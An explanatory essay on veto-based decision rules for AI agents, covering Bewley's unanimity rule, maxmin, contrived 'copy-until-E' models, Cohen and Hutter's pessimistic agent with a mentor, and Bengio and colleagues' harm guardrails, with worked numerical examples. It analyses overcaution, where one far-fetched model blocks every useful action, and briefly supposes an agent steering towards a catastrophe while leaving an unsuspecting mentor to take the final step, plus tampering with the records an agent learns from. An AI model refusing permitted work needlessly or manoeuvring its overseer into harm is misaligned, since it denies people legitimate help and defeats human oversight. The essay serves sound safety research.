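# Choosing the models an agent must consult before it acts: plausible sets and the single-model veto

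## The unanimity rule and a worked example

Under the unanimity rule, an agent facing uncertainty consults several models of the world and compares an action with a default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. It acts only if every model gives the action a higher expected value than the default, so any one model can veto the action. The economist Truman Bewley proposed the rule in a 1986 paper, published in 2002, for decision makers who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. Some recent designs for AI agents use a similar rule. In *SafeCommit* (2026), an agent takes an external action only when it is safe across a calibrated set of plausible worlds, and otherwise gathers evidence or falls back on a more conservative option.

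The outcome then depends on which models the agent consults. The agent may miss the real danger if the set is too small, but a larger set may include a far-fetched model that blocks every useful action.

### Models, weights and expected value

A model here is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what follows each action. Sensible models can disagree about the same facts. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) imagined John and Lisa, a couple of 70-year-old smokers, and looked up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five online calculators. John's risk was 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 percent, and Lisa's was 11, 11, 21, 27 and 27 percent. The five calculators form a model set, the models an agent consults before it acts. Suppose that extra insurance is worth its price to anyone whose risk is above 15 percent. John's risk is above that threshold on all five calculators.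 Lisa's is above it on only three, although her average risk is 19.4 percent. An agent that goes by the average buys extra insurance for both of them. An agent that requires unanimity buys it for John and leaves Lisa with her existing cover.

The expected value of an action under a model is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability under that model. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4.

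Agents seldom find all their models equally credible. A model's prior weight is the probability an agent gives it before seeing the evidence, and its posterior weight is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other: multiply each prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the evidence that in fact arrived, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1. If two models start level, and one gave the evidence a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.1, their posterior weights are 2/3 and 1/3. (Economists also use "prior" for a whole probability distribution over states of the world, so their "set of priors" is a model set.)

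Bayes' rule can only distribute weight among the models on the list. Realizability is the assumption that the true model is among those the agent can consider. Marinacci (2015) makes an assumption of this kind in *Model Uncertainty*. He admits that it is "unverifiable in general and so of a metaphysical nature", but he thinks it supports a fruitful way of joining theory to data.

### Bewley's rule

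Write V_m(f) for the expected value of an option f under model m. As Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, set out Bewley's rule, an option f replaces the status quo g if and only if

V_m(f) > V_m(g) for every model m in the set.

If the set contains only one model, the unanimity rule is ordinary expected-utility choice. Each added model can only rule out actions, so a larger set permits the same actions or fewer.

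*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes the rule in terms of a board of experts, one for each model. For example, epidemiologists in March 2020 might have had to advise a prime minister on whether to impose a lockdown or pursue herd immunity. The choice is clear if all of them expect the lockdown to do better, but a single expert who disagrees breaks unanimity, and in that sense every expert holds a veto.

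When one option is better under some models and worse under others, the rule leaves the two unranked. Gilboa and Marinacci attribute this to ignorance about probabilities alone, because Bewley assumes that the agent can always rank outcomes that are certain. In Bewley's account, the agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every model. Gilboa and Marinacci find this a reasonable description of how organisations behave, but add that many people consider it less than rational. In an AI agent the inertia is deliberate, but it protects only against bad actions, so it helps little when the default is itself dangerous.

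The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true model is in the set, any action the agent takes beats the default under the true model, because it beats the default under every model in the set. The proof doesn't use posterior weights. The guarantee covers only expected value, so a permitted action can still turn out badly by chance. It also requires the agent to have kept the true model in the set it consults, which is a stronger condition than realizability (being able to conceive of the true model). The guarantee in *SafeCommit* likewise holds only as far as the set covers the real world and the agent correctly works out which actions are safe in each world.

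Bewley's inequality is strict, so the agent does not take an action that only ties with the default under even one model. Later versions, including the theorem of Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler discussed below, use "at least as high" instead, and Gilboa and Marinacci warn that the two forms are not equivalent in general. The strict form is safer for an agent with a trusted default.

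### Averaging and maxmin

The usual Bayesian alternative is to average the models' expected values, using their posterior weights. As Gilboa and Marinacci observe, an expectation of expectations is again an expectation, so averaging amounts to trusting one blended model. Averaging ranks every pair of options. A model with little weight has little influence unless the loss it predicts is enormous. Any action that passes unanimity also passes averaging, whatever the weights, because an average of positive numbers is positive, but an action can pass averaging and still fail unanimity.

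Maxmin, a second alternative, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The agent scores each option by its lowest expected value across the set and picks the option with the highest score. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard axioms in 1989. Maxmin also ranks every pair of options, and it ignores posterior weights.

If the default has the same value under every model, maxmin and unanimity give the same verdict on a single proposed action, since the action's lowest gain over the default is positive exactly when all its gains are. The rules can differ when the default's value also varies across models. Suppose the default is worth 8 under one model and −3 under another, while an action is worth 5 and −2. An agent using maxmin acts, because −2 is better than −3, but an agent using unanimity keeps the default, because it is worth more than the action under the first model. Echenique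 and colleagues propose an even more conservative rule, under which the action's worst case must beat the default's best case. That rule would block the action even if it were worth 9 and −2, which is better than the default under both models.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) explain how unanimity and maxmin fit together in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Unanimity represents the objective kind and maxmin the subjective kind. Two axioms connect them. Consistency requires that whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational. Caution requires that, if there is no objective case for choosing an uncertain option over a certain one, the decision maker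 regards the certain option as at least as good. Together with standard background axioms, these two conditions hold exactly when a single set of models yields both rankings, one by unanimity and the other by maxmin. Maxmin is then one way to extend the unanimity ranking to the pairs of options it leaves unranked.

The completion must value an uncertain option at its worst case, because any other value violates Caution or Consistency. Suppose an agent valued the option above its worst case. It would then prefer the option to a certain payoff between that value and the worst case. But at least one model puts the option below that payoff, so unanimity does not support the option, and preferring it violates Caution. By a similar argument, valuing the option below its worst case violates Consistency.

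The argument therefore depends mainly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues describe as much more demanding than Consistency. They acknowledge the common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable. Without Caution, Consistency still allows maxmin over a smaller set of the original models. If the agent also satisfies the independence axiom of standard expected-utility theory, that set contains only one model. Other alternatives to the worst-case rule, such as alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity preferences, keep the original set but are less pessimistic.

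Their appendix shows that adding mixtures of models already in the set does not change any of the unanimity rule's verdicts. The verdicts depend only on the extreme models, so a designer cannot weaken a veto by adding compromise models.

Maxmin has a further drawback when information arrives in stages, as Bastianello and colleagues show. Suppose the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. Low has a probability of 1/3 under every model, but the split of the remaining 2/3 between medium and high varies widely. A bet that pays 1 on "medium or high" is worth 2/3 under every model. A bet that pays 1 on "low or high" is worth little more than 1/3 under some models, so the maxmin agent takes the first bet. The agent then learns that sensitivity is not high. Because some models give medium almost no probability, the worst case for the first bet drops to nearly 0, while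 the worst case for the second is still about 1/3. The agent now wishes it had taken the second bet. Both bets would have paid if sensitivity had been high, so the agent regrets its choice in the only case where the choice made a difference.

Unanimity stays consistent over time if the agent updates each model separately by Bayes' rule. To make maxmin consistent too, Bastianello and colleagues enlarge the set with models that combine one model's probabilities for tomorrow's news with other models' beliefs after the news arrives. The original models keep their vetoes and the new ones gain vetoes too, so an agent that gets consistency this way acts less often.

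### Five models and two stakes

An agent can take one untried action or a default worth 0 under every model. The action gains 10 if it is harmless and loses L if it is harmful. Five models, A to E, give different probabilities of harm, p. Under each model, the expected value of the action is 10(1 − p) − Lp, or 10 − (10 + L)p. L is 1,000 in case 1 and 15,000 in case 2.

| Model | Posterior weight | Harm probability p | Value in case 1 (L = 1,000) | Value in case 2 (L = 15,000) |
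|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 9.90 | 8.50 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 9.80 | 7.00 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.0005 | 9.50 | 2.50 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.9 | −899 | −13,499 |
| Weighted average | | 0.00098 | 9.01 | −4.78 |

The action beats the default under a model only if p is below 10/(10 + L), which is about 1 in 100 in case 1 and 1 in 1,500 in case 2. The value of p is well below both thresholds under models A to D and above both under model E. An agent that requires unanimity among all five models therefore refuses the action in both cases, as does an agent that uses maxmin. An agent that averages over the models accepts the action in case 1 and refuses it in case 2.

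Model E has the same small weight throughout, but it lowers the average by 0.90 in case 1 and by 13.50 in case 2. If the other four models kept their relative weights, an averaging agent would refuse only once E's weight passed about 1.1 percent in case 1 and about 0.065 percent in case 2. An agent using the unanimity rule has no such threshold and would refuse even if E's weight were one in a billion, as long as E stayed in the set.

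Suppose the agent can also take a half-size version of the action, which gains 5 or loses half of L. The full version ranks higher under models A to D, but the half-size version ranks higher under E because it halves the loss, so the unanimity rule cannot rank the two. Maxmin ranks the half-size version higher, at −449.5 against −899 in case 1, though both still rank below the default.

Whether refusal is wise depends on whether E is true. If one of the other four models is true, the agent in case 1 gives up between 9.5 and 10 in expected value each time it declines. If E is true, the averaging agent in case 1 accepts an action with an expected loss of 899. Averaging does well only across all the models taken together, and only if the weights are sound. The figures in the table are the same whether E is the only model that predicts a real danger or a contrived one that fits past data as well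 as a sound model but adds an arbitrary clause predicting harm from this untried action.

Without E in the set, unanimity permits the action in both cases, with worst values of 9.5 and 2.5. Both refusals therefore depend on a model with a thousandth of the posterior weight. The axioms do not help a designer decide whether to keep it. They show that an agent with certain preferences behaves as if it consulted some set of models, but a designer has to choose the set before the agent has any preferences. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is "ultimately a subjective matter", and compare it to picking a significance level for a statistical test. For an agent with a veto rule, the designer must make a similar choice about which models belong in the set and what justifies leaving one out.

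## How one model can block every action

A designer who has to choose a model set might start with a cautious policy: keep every model that fits the data. An agent with such a set would never do anything new. The argument has four steps:

1. Adding a model to the set can only remove permitted actions.
2. Take any event that has never happened. If the agent can consider a rich enough class of models, one of them copies the best model until the event happens, then predicts the worst possible outcome forever.
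3. Data gathered before the event cannot tell the copy from the original.
4. So a set that keeps every model consistent with the data contains the copy, which vetoes any action that would bring the event about.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 holds because each added model brings a new veto and leaves the existing ones in place.

Under maxmin, by contrast, adding a model can permit an action. In the earlier example, the default was worth 8 under one model and −3 under another, and the action was worth 5 and −2. A maxmin agent that consults only the first model keeps the default, but it switches to the action if it adds the second.

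Cohen and Hutter (2020) construct the copy for step 2 in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, so 0 is the worst possible reward, not the value of the default. Let E be an event the agent could cause (not model E in the table). The copy-until-E model gives the same probabilities as the true model until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. A program for it runs the true model and checks at each step whether E has happened.

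The check takes extra time and memory, so the agent's class of models contains the copy only if the class allows for both. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model computable within limits loose enough to cover the original model plus the check. A short, hand-written list of models may contain no such copies, but it is also less likely to contain the true model.

Step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. Both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes before E, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. Suppose model E in the worked example is model A with an added clause predicting harm from the untried action. Model A has 500 times the weight of model E, and this ratio stays the same however much data arrives before the agent acts. Model E's weight can even increase. If new observations ruled out models B, C and D, it would double from 0.1 to about 0.2 percent.

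Trying the action does help tell the two models apart. One harmless trial would refute a model that was certain of harm, but model E puts the probability of harm at 0.9, so each harmless trial only divides its weight relative to model A by 10. After ten harmless trials, model A outweighs model E by five trillion to one. The data still haven't contradicted model E, so an agent that keeps every model consistent with the data refuses the action.

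The conclusion in step 4 also depends on what counts as new. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. It may have taken a ferry before, but never on a Tuesday in the rain. Each more detailed description allows another copy, so the agent can end up refusing familiar actions too. The added detail makes a model more complex, so a prior that favours simple models gives it less weight, but the unanimity rule ignores weight.

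### Ferries on Tuesdays

In the post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen describes his proposed training method, in which an adversary looks for a world-model that predicts low rewards for the agent but fits past data almost as well as the best model. The agent then learns to act inside that world-model. For example, the adversary might choose a world-model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Cohen admits that if the adversary can find a plausible story against every action, the agent can't act.

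Cohen suggests adding training data that show some actions turning out well. A designer could also try to make bad models more complex, then keep only the simpler models. Or the agent could be pessimistic about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and risk-neutral about ferries. But selective pessimism requires the designer to know which questions are dangerous, whereas Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids failures nobody has specified. Cohen adds that an agent hampered by pessimism would be a "graceful failure" rather than a catastrophic one, but that is true only if the default is safe.

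In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The first open problem they list is overcautiousness. They warn that some simple theories might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. They ask whether one can limit this problem, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

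A contrived model can also keep an averaging agent on one fixed policy, but it needs far more weight than it would under a unanimity rule. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over all computable environments. It gives most of the prior weight to a model in which any departure from a fixed policy brings zero reward forever. If this model starts with 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments, that ratio stays the same while the agent follows the policy. Departing is then worth at most 1/101, so the agent complies as long as it expects more than 0.01 from complying. If the policy were the default under a unanimity rule, the same model could block every departure, however small its weight.

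Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can alleviate the problem, but for an agent with a safety veto, exploring means trying the actions the veto is meant to block.

### Why the same model protects the agent

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has described the event to it. Their proof relies on copy-until-E models, so a designer who banned these models could no longer rely on the proof.

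Suppose E is a catastrophe. If the agent's set is large enough, the copy-until-E model stays in it. Causing E is worth 0 under that model, so its worst-case value is also 0. If another action has a worst case above 0, the agent prefers that action. Otherwise it asks its mentor to choose. The agent thus avoids E without a model of how E works. The clause about E is as arbitrary as the one about ferries, but it happens to concern a real danger.

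A filter that removed every arbitrary clause would therefore also remove the guarantee. The agent cannot keep only the clauses about real catastrophes, because it has no list of them. The mentor can partly solve this problem. If the mentor causes E and rewards stay above 0, that result refutes the copy.

Far-fetched possibilities are also a problem for agents without a veto. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that seeks reward but is penalized for straying from a learned imitation of a trusted person. If the imitation averages over hypotheses about the person, the agent can exploit far-fetched possibilities that the average does not firmly exclude. A pessimistic imitation rules out anything the person might never do, so it leaves the agent fewer such possibilities to exploit.

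### Four kinds of lone dissenter

A model that alone opposes an action may be contrived, mistaken, malign or correct. Suppose an agent runs a reservoir and is considering opening a sluice gate that has been shut for years. Each of the following models would have the same small weight and predict a 90 percent chance that the dam fails:

- A contrived model adds a clause saying that dams fail if old gates open on a Tuesday.
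- A mistaken model has the wrong figure for the strength of the concrete.
- A malign model attributes the sensor readings to a hidden actor, who reports them truthfully until a lie is useful and wants the reservoir to overflow.
- A correct model includes a real crack that inspectors have missed.

Bengio and colleagues use a committee of wise people to illustrate how a dissenter can be right. The members' theories fit the data equally well, and one member has the right theory, but nobody knows which member. If the committee averages its members' harm estimates, the majority can outweigh that member's warning. To be sure of not understating the risk, the committee has to use the highest estimate any member gives.

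A malign model can do less damage under unanimity than under averaging. By step 1, it cannot make the agent take an action that another model vetoes. It can only block actions, which may leave the agent with a dangerous default or steer it towards one of the remaining options. If the agent averages, a malign model with enough weight can also get a harmful action approved.

The agent cannot tell these models apart by their weights or verdicts, so it needs other information. Past accuracy should expose the mistaken model, because that model would also mispredict how far the dam wall bends on ordinary days. It does not expose the contrived model, which has the same record as the model it copies, or the malign one, whose hidden actor has told the truth so far.

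Simplicity counts against the Tuesday clause, but a real hazard may also need a long description. Simplicity also depends on the language used to write the models. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can give most of the weight to a model that punishes every departure from an arbitrary policy.

A model's reasons may be more informative than its forecast alone. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that can list the claims behind a forecast and give a probability for each. Its training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. They expect an explanation involving a hidden agent to appear among these claims, where people can inspect it, but concede that the network may encode beliefs that it cannot express in words.

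A similar check on dissenting models would catch a forecast of dam failure that did not follow from the reasons given for it. The Tuesday clause would pass because it does imply that the dam will fail, even though nothing supports the clause itself. The correct model's reasons, by contrast, would include a crack that an inspector could look for.

Another possible test is to reverse the claim. The data support "Tuesday openings destroy dams" no more than "Tuesday openings strengthen dams". If the two claims have equal weight and equal stakes, they cancel out for an agent that averages over models, but only the harmful one affects an agent that requires unanimity. The claim about the crack has no equally credible opposite, because there are good reasons to think that cracks weaken dams.

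### Sets of beliefs that never learn

Philosophers have found a similar problem with beliefs. Some represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, so that someone with little evidence need not settle on a single probability. But if the set is too permissive, evidence may never narrow it.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. You are about to flip a coin of unknown bias, and you include every prior that your evidence allows, so your probabilities for heads cover everything between 0 and 1. You flip the coin 1,000 times and get 500 heads. Each prior moves towards one half, but for any number between 0 and 1, some prior still gives heads that probability on the next flip. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce accepts it, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't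 know how to learn from the flips.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, traces the problem to stubborn priors. He considers a family of priors that, after h heads in n flips, give the next flip a probability of heads of

(sq + h) / (s + n),

where q is the starting probability and s measures stubbornness. Take a prior with q = 0.9. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, its probability of heads is about 0.504 if s is 10, but still about 0.9 if s is a million. Every prior in the family eventually approaches the truth. The full set never does, because it always contains priors that are more stubborn still.

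Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting probabilities, a possibility Joyce mentions, does not remove the inertia. Whatever range remains and whatever the data, for any value in the range there is some prior that starts inside the range and ends up at that value. Bradley proposes capping s, an idea he credits to the statistician Peter Walley. With a cap of 10, the 1,000 flips narrow the range to between 0.495 and 0.505. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, treats the ability to learn as a requirement on the whole set, but Bradley replies that a cap on each prior is enough.

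Capping s can also end some vetoes. Suppose the models represent trials of an action as flips of a coin that lands on "harm" or "no harm". With s capped at 10, every model's harm probability is below 10/(10 + n) after n harmless trials. At the stakes in the worked example, the veto would end after 1,000 harmless trials in case 1 and 15,000 in case 2. Until then, the veto would stop the agent from running these trials itself, so the data would have to come from elsewhere.

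The cap works only because, under these priors, each trial is evidence about the next. It fails for a copy-until-E model, in which nothing before E is evidence about what follows.

Bradley does not think every set should be able to learn. The vacuous set contains all probability functions, including some that make tails almost certain after a run of heads. Walley called such models "rather trivial" in 1991, and Bradley considers them the right response to complete ignorance. But he argues that people are almost never completely ignorant and can usually make some provisional assumptions about how observations are related.

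Vallinder argues that the problem extends far beyond coins, because people who must include every prior compatible with their evidence will have the widest possible range of probabilities for any claim that the evidence neither proves nor disproves. One response is to discard priors that gave the evidence too low a probability, but the result can then depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and the set may end up empty. This method might remove the mistaken reservoir model, but it could not remove a copy-until-E model while keeping the original, because both gave the evidence the same probability.

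Vallinder sees more promise in accepting that the choice of priors is partly subjective, or in weighting the priors. Weights let people learn from evidence even if the range of probabilities stays the same. But they don't affect an agent that requires unanimity unless the designer also uses them to decide which models get a veto.

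## Keeping the models with the most posterior weight

An agent can rank its models by posterior weight and give a veto only to those at the top. It updates the ranking after every observation, so a model can lose its veto and later regain it.

### Two cut-off rules

Cohen and Hutter use a coverage fraction, β, between 0 and 1. Their agent adds models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β.

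Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use a relative weight threshold, α. If w_n is the posterior weight of the model ranked n, their agent keeps that model if and only if

w_n ≥ α(w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n).

In other words, a model's weight must be at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A larger β gives a larger set, but a larger α gives a smaller one. In the worked example, the models enter the two sets at these values:

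| Model | Posterior weight | Combined weight of this model and those above | In the β-set if | In the α-set if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | always | always |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | β ≥ 0.50 | α ≤ 0.375 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.95 | β ≥ 0.80 | α ≤ 0.158 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.999 | β ≥ 0.95 | α ≤ 0.049 |
| E | 0.001 | 1 | β ≥ 0.999 | α ≤ 0.001 |

As before, the verdict depends on whether E is in the set. An agent with β = 0.998 accepts the action in case 1, and an agent with β = 0.999 refuses it. The cut-offs are the same in case 2, where the possible loss is 15 times as large, because neither rule takes the stakes into account.

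If β = 1 − α, both sets contain every model whose weight is at least α, and the β-set contains the whole α-set. Each model in the α-set weighs at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it. The models below it weigh at least α times their own combined weight, since α is at most 1. Because the weights of all the models sum to 1, adding these two bounds shows that the model and those below it together weigh at least α. The models above it therefore weigh at most 1 − α = β, so the β-rule includes this model too.

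But the β-set can be much larger. Suppose a thousand different contrived models split E's weight of 0.001 equally, and each predicts a 90 percent chance of harm. With β = 0.9995, the agent keeps about half of them and refuses the action. With α = 0.0005, it keeps none and accepts, because each has only a millionth of the total weight.

Unlike the β-rule, the α-rule also limits how many models can have a veto. An inequality in the guardrail paper by Bengio and colleagues implies that if α is 0.001 and the top model has a weight of 0.5, at most 693 models can qualify, however many the agent can consider.

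### The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids causing an unprecedented event E as long as its set contains the copy-until-E model, which predicts zero reward once E has happened. Their Probably Respecting Precedent theorem shows how large β must be to keep that model in the set. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except perhaps by its mentor's choice, is at least

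1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

Here μ is the true model and w(μ) is its prior weight. The constant c_E is the copy's prior weight divided by the true model's, so c_E w(μ) is the copy's prior weight. The chance of failure is therefore at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior weight, where 1 − β is the share of weight the agent may ignore.

The proof has three steps:

1. The models outside the set weigh less than 1 − β in total, so the copy is in the set whenever it weighs more than that.
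2. Until E happens, the copy's posterior weight is always c_E times the true model's, because the two make the same predictions.
3. So the copy can drop out only if the true model's posterior weight falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. The agent is unlikely to see such a fall if this level is far below the true model's prior weight.

The third step uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Here the martingale is 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight. Suppose the true model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on a coin flip, another model gives it 0.9, and each model has a weight of 0.5. The martingale starts at 2. Heads would cut the true model's weight to 0.357 and raise the martingale to 2.8. Tails would raise the weight to 0.833 and lower the martingale to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely under the true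 model, so the expected next value is 2.

Doob's martingale inequality implies that a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If the price had a greater chance than that of multiplying by c, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for it to do so. The true model's posterior weight therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of falling to a hundredth of its prior weight at any point in the agent's lifetime.

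If the weights in the table are prior weights, A is the true model and E is its copy, then w(μ) is 0.5, c_E is 0.002 and their product is 0.001. With β = 0.999 the copy starts in the set, but the theorem guarantees nothing, because the slightest fall in the copy's weight could remove it. The designer needs β = 0.99999 for a 99 percent guarantee.

The required β also depends on the event. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, each extra bit needed to describe the event halves c_E and doubles the limit on the chance of failure. A β that gives a 99 percent guarantee for one event then gives no guarantee for an event that takes seven more bits to describe. Since nobody has described the event to the agent, the designer can't be sure how many bits it takes.

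Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. This can make w(μ) quite large but can't raise c_E, so 1 − β must still be well below c_E.

The exception for the mentor matters as well. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Someone watching the choices will eventually be 99 percent certain that they don't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. If β is close enough to 1, the theorem makes it unlikely that the choice that brings the observer to 99 percent is the agent's, so it must nearly always be the mentor's. An agent could likewise bring a catastrophe close and leave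 an unsuspecting mentor to take the final step.

The theorem does restrict what the agent does by itself. Cohen and Hutter apply it to the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes such an action also approaches 1.

### Matching the mentor's performance

A β high enough for a useful guarantee can let in many contrived models, which could make the agent ask its mentor for help more often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking still falls to zero, and that in the long run the agent's own choices are worth at least as much as the mentor's.

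At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were right. The agent asks the mentor to choose if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

The mentor's choices produce evidence about actions the agent would not have tried alone. If the mentor safely takes ferries on Tuesdays, a model that predicts disaster on those trips loses posterior weight and eventually drops out of the set. Models that predict disaster from things the mentor never does can remain, but they don't prevent the agent from doing as well as the mentor. Over time, all the models in the set come to make the same predictions as the true model about the consequences of what the agent actually does.

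Cohen and Hutter could not bound how long the agent takes to catch up. In general environments, no algorithm can guarantee small total losses, because a single mistake may be irreversible. They also assume that the true model and the mentor's real policy are among those the agent can consider, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

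The α-rule comes from work on an agent that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The agent's models describe the demonstrator rather than the world, and each gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take next. The agent's probability of taking an action is the lowest that any model in its α-set gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

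Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives both 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. Any model in the set can veto an action by giving it a probability of 0. If the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action without asking.

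Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also limit how often the imitator asks. Take the probability of asking at each step, cube it and add up the cubes over all time. The expected total is at most

k(24/w + 12)/α³,

where k is the number of possible actions. The imitator may never stop asking completely, but it asks less and less often.

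This limit applies at any finite time, unlike Cohen and Hutter's results on performance. The proof depends on the α-rule. As data accumulate, the weighted average of the top n models' forecasts approaches the truth. Each model in the α-set has at least a share α of the weight in the average of its own forecasts and those of the models ranked above it, so it can't stay wrong without making that average wrong too. In a β-set, a model's share can be so small that its errors hardly affect the average.

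Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, the answer to each question is yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve probabilities give 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

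The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients requested a recommendation in roughly a third of the steps, so the imitator handled more than 95 percent of the requests without help. It remained cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave a particular recommendation a probability of 0.22, but another model in the set gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

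If all the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. The theoretical limit on asking is extremely loose by comparison. For an experiment in which the imitator asked 487 times, it limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Cohen and colleagues also show that an event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts. This limit is also loose. With the travel agency's numbers, it would be informative only for events with an astronomically small probability.

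### Bounding the true risk of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the α-rule to theories of the world. The designer chooses δ, an accepted probability of failure. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, that theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The martingale argument applies again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, so it stays above α. Any theory with posterior weight above α qualifies, because the combined weight in the α-rule is at most 1.

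If the set contains the true theory, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least as high as the true probability, so their guardrail can use it as an upper bound on the risk. In the worked example, a guardrail that blocks an action when this bound exceeds the break-even probability of harm makes the same decisions as the unanimity rule.

Suppose again that the table shows prior weights, and that the designer wants a 99 percent guarantee, so δ is 0.01. The required α depends on which model is true:

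| True model | Prior weight | α must be below | Is E in the set just below that value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.005 | No |
| B | 0.30 | 0.003 | No |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0015 | No |
| D | 0.049 | 0.00049 | Yes |
| E | 0.001 | 0.00001 | Yes |

With α = 0.0014, the agent has a 99 percent guarantee if A, B or C is true, and it accepts the action. To extend the guarantee to D, the designer must lower α below 0.00049. That adds E to the set, so the agent refuses the action even though it is worth taking under D.

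Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cut-off. It is the largest product of any theory's harm probability and posterior weight, divided by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. If A is true, the bound is 0.18, far too high for the action to pass. An α-set with α = 0.0049 gives a bound of 0.0005. If D is true, the bound without a cut-off is useless because it is above 1.

A small α can also protect the records that the agent learns from. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, while another predicts only when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay in the set until the first false record. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

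Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, like the levers on slot machines. Each arm has a list of features, and a hidden code of ten binary digits determines which features raise its average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible codes is a theory, and all the theories start with equal weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

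Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' harm estimates, though sometimes it did worse on both rewards and deaths.

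The prior weight of the true theory was known in this game because it was set to 1/1,024. A 99 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.00001, which is in the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything. At larger values of α, the highest estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low.

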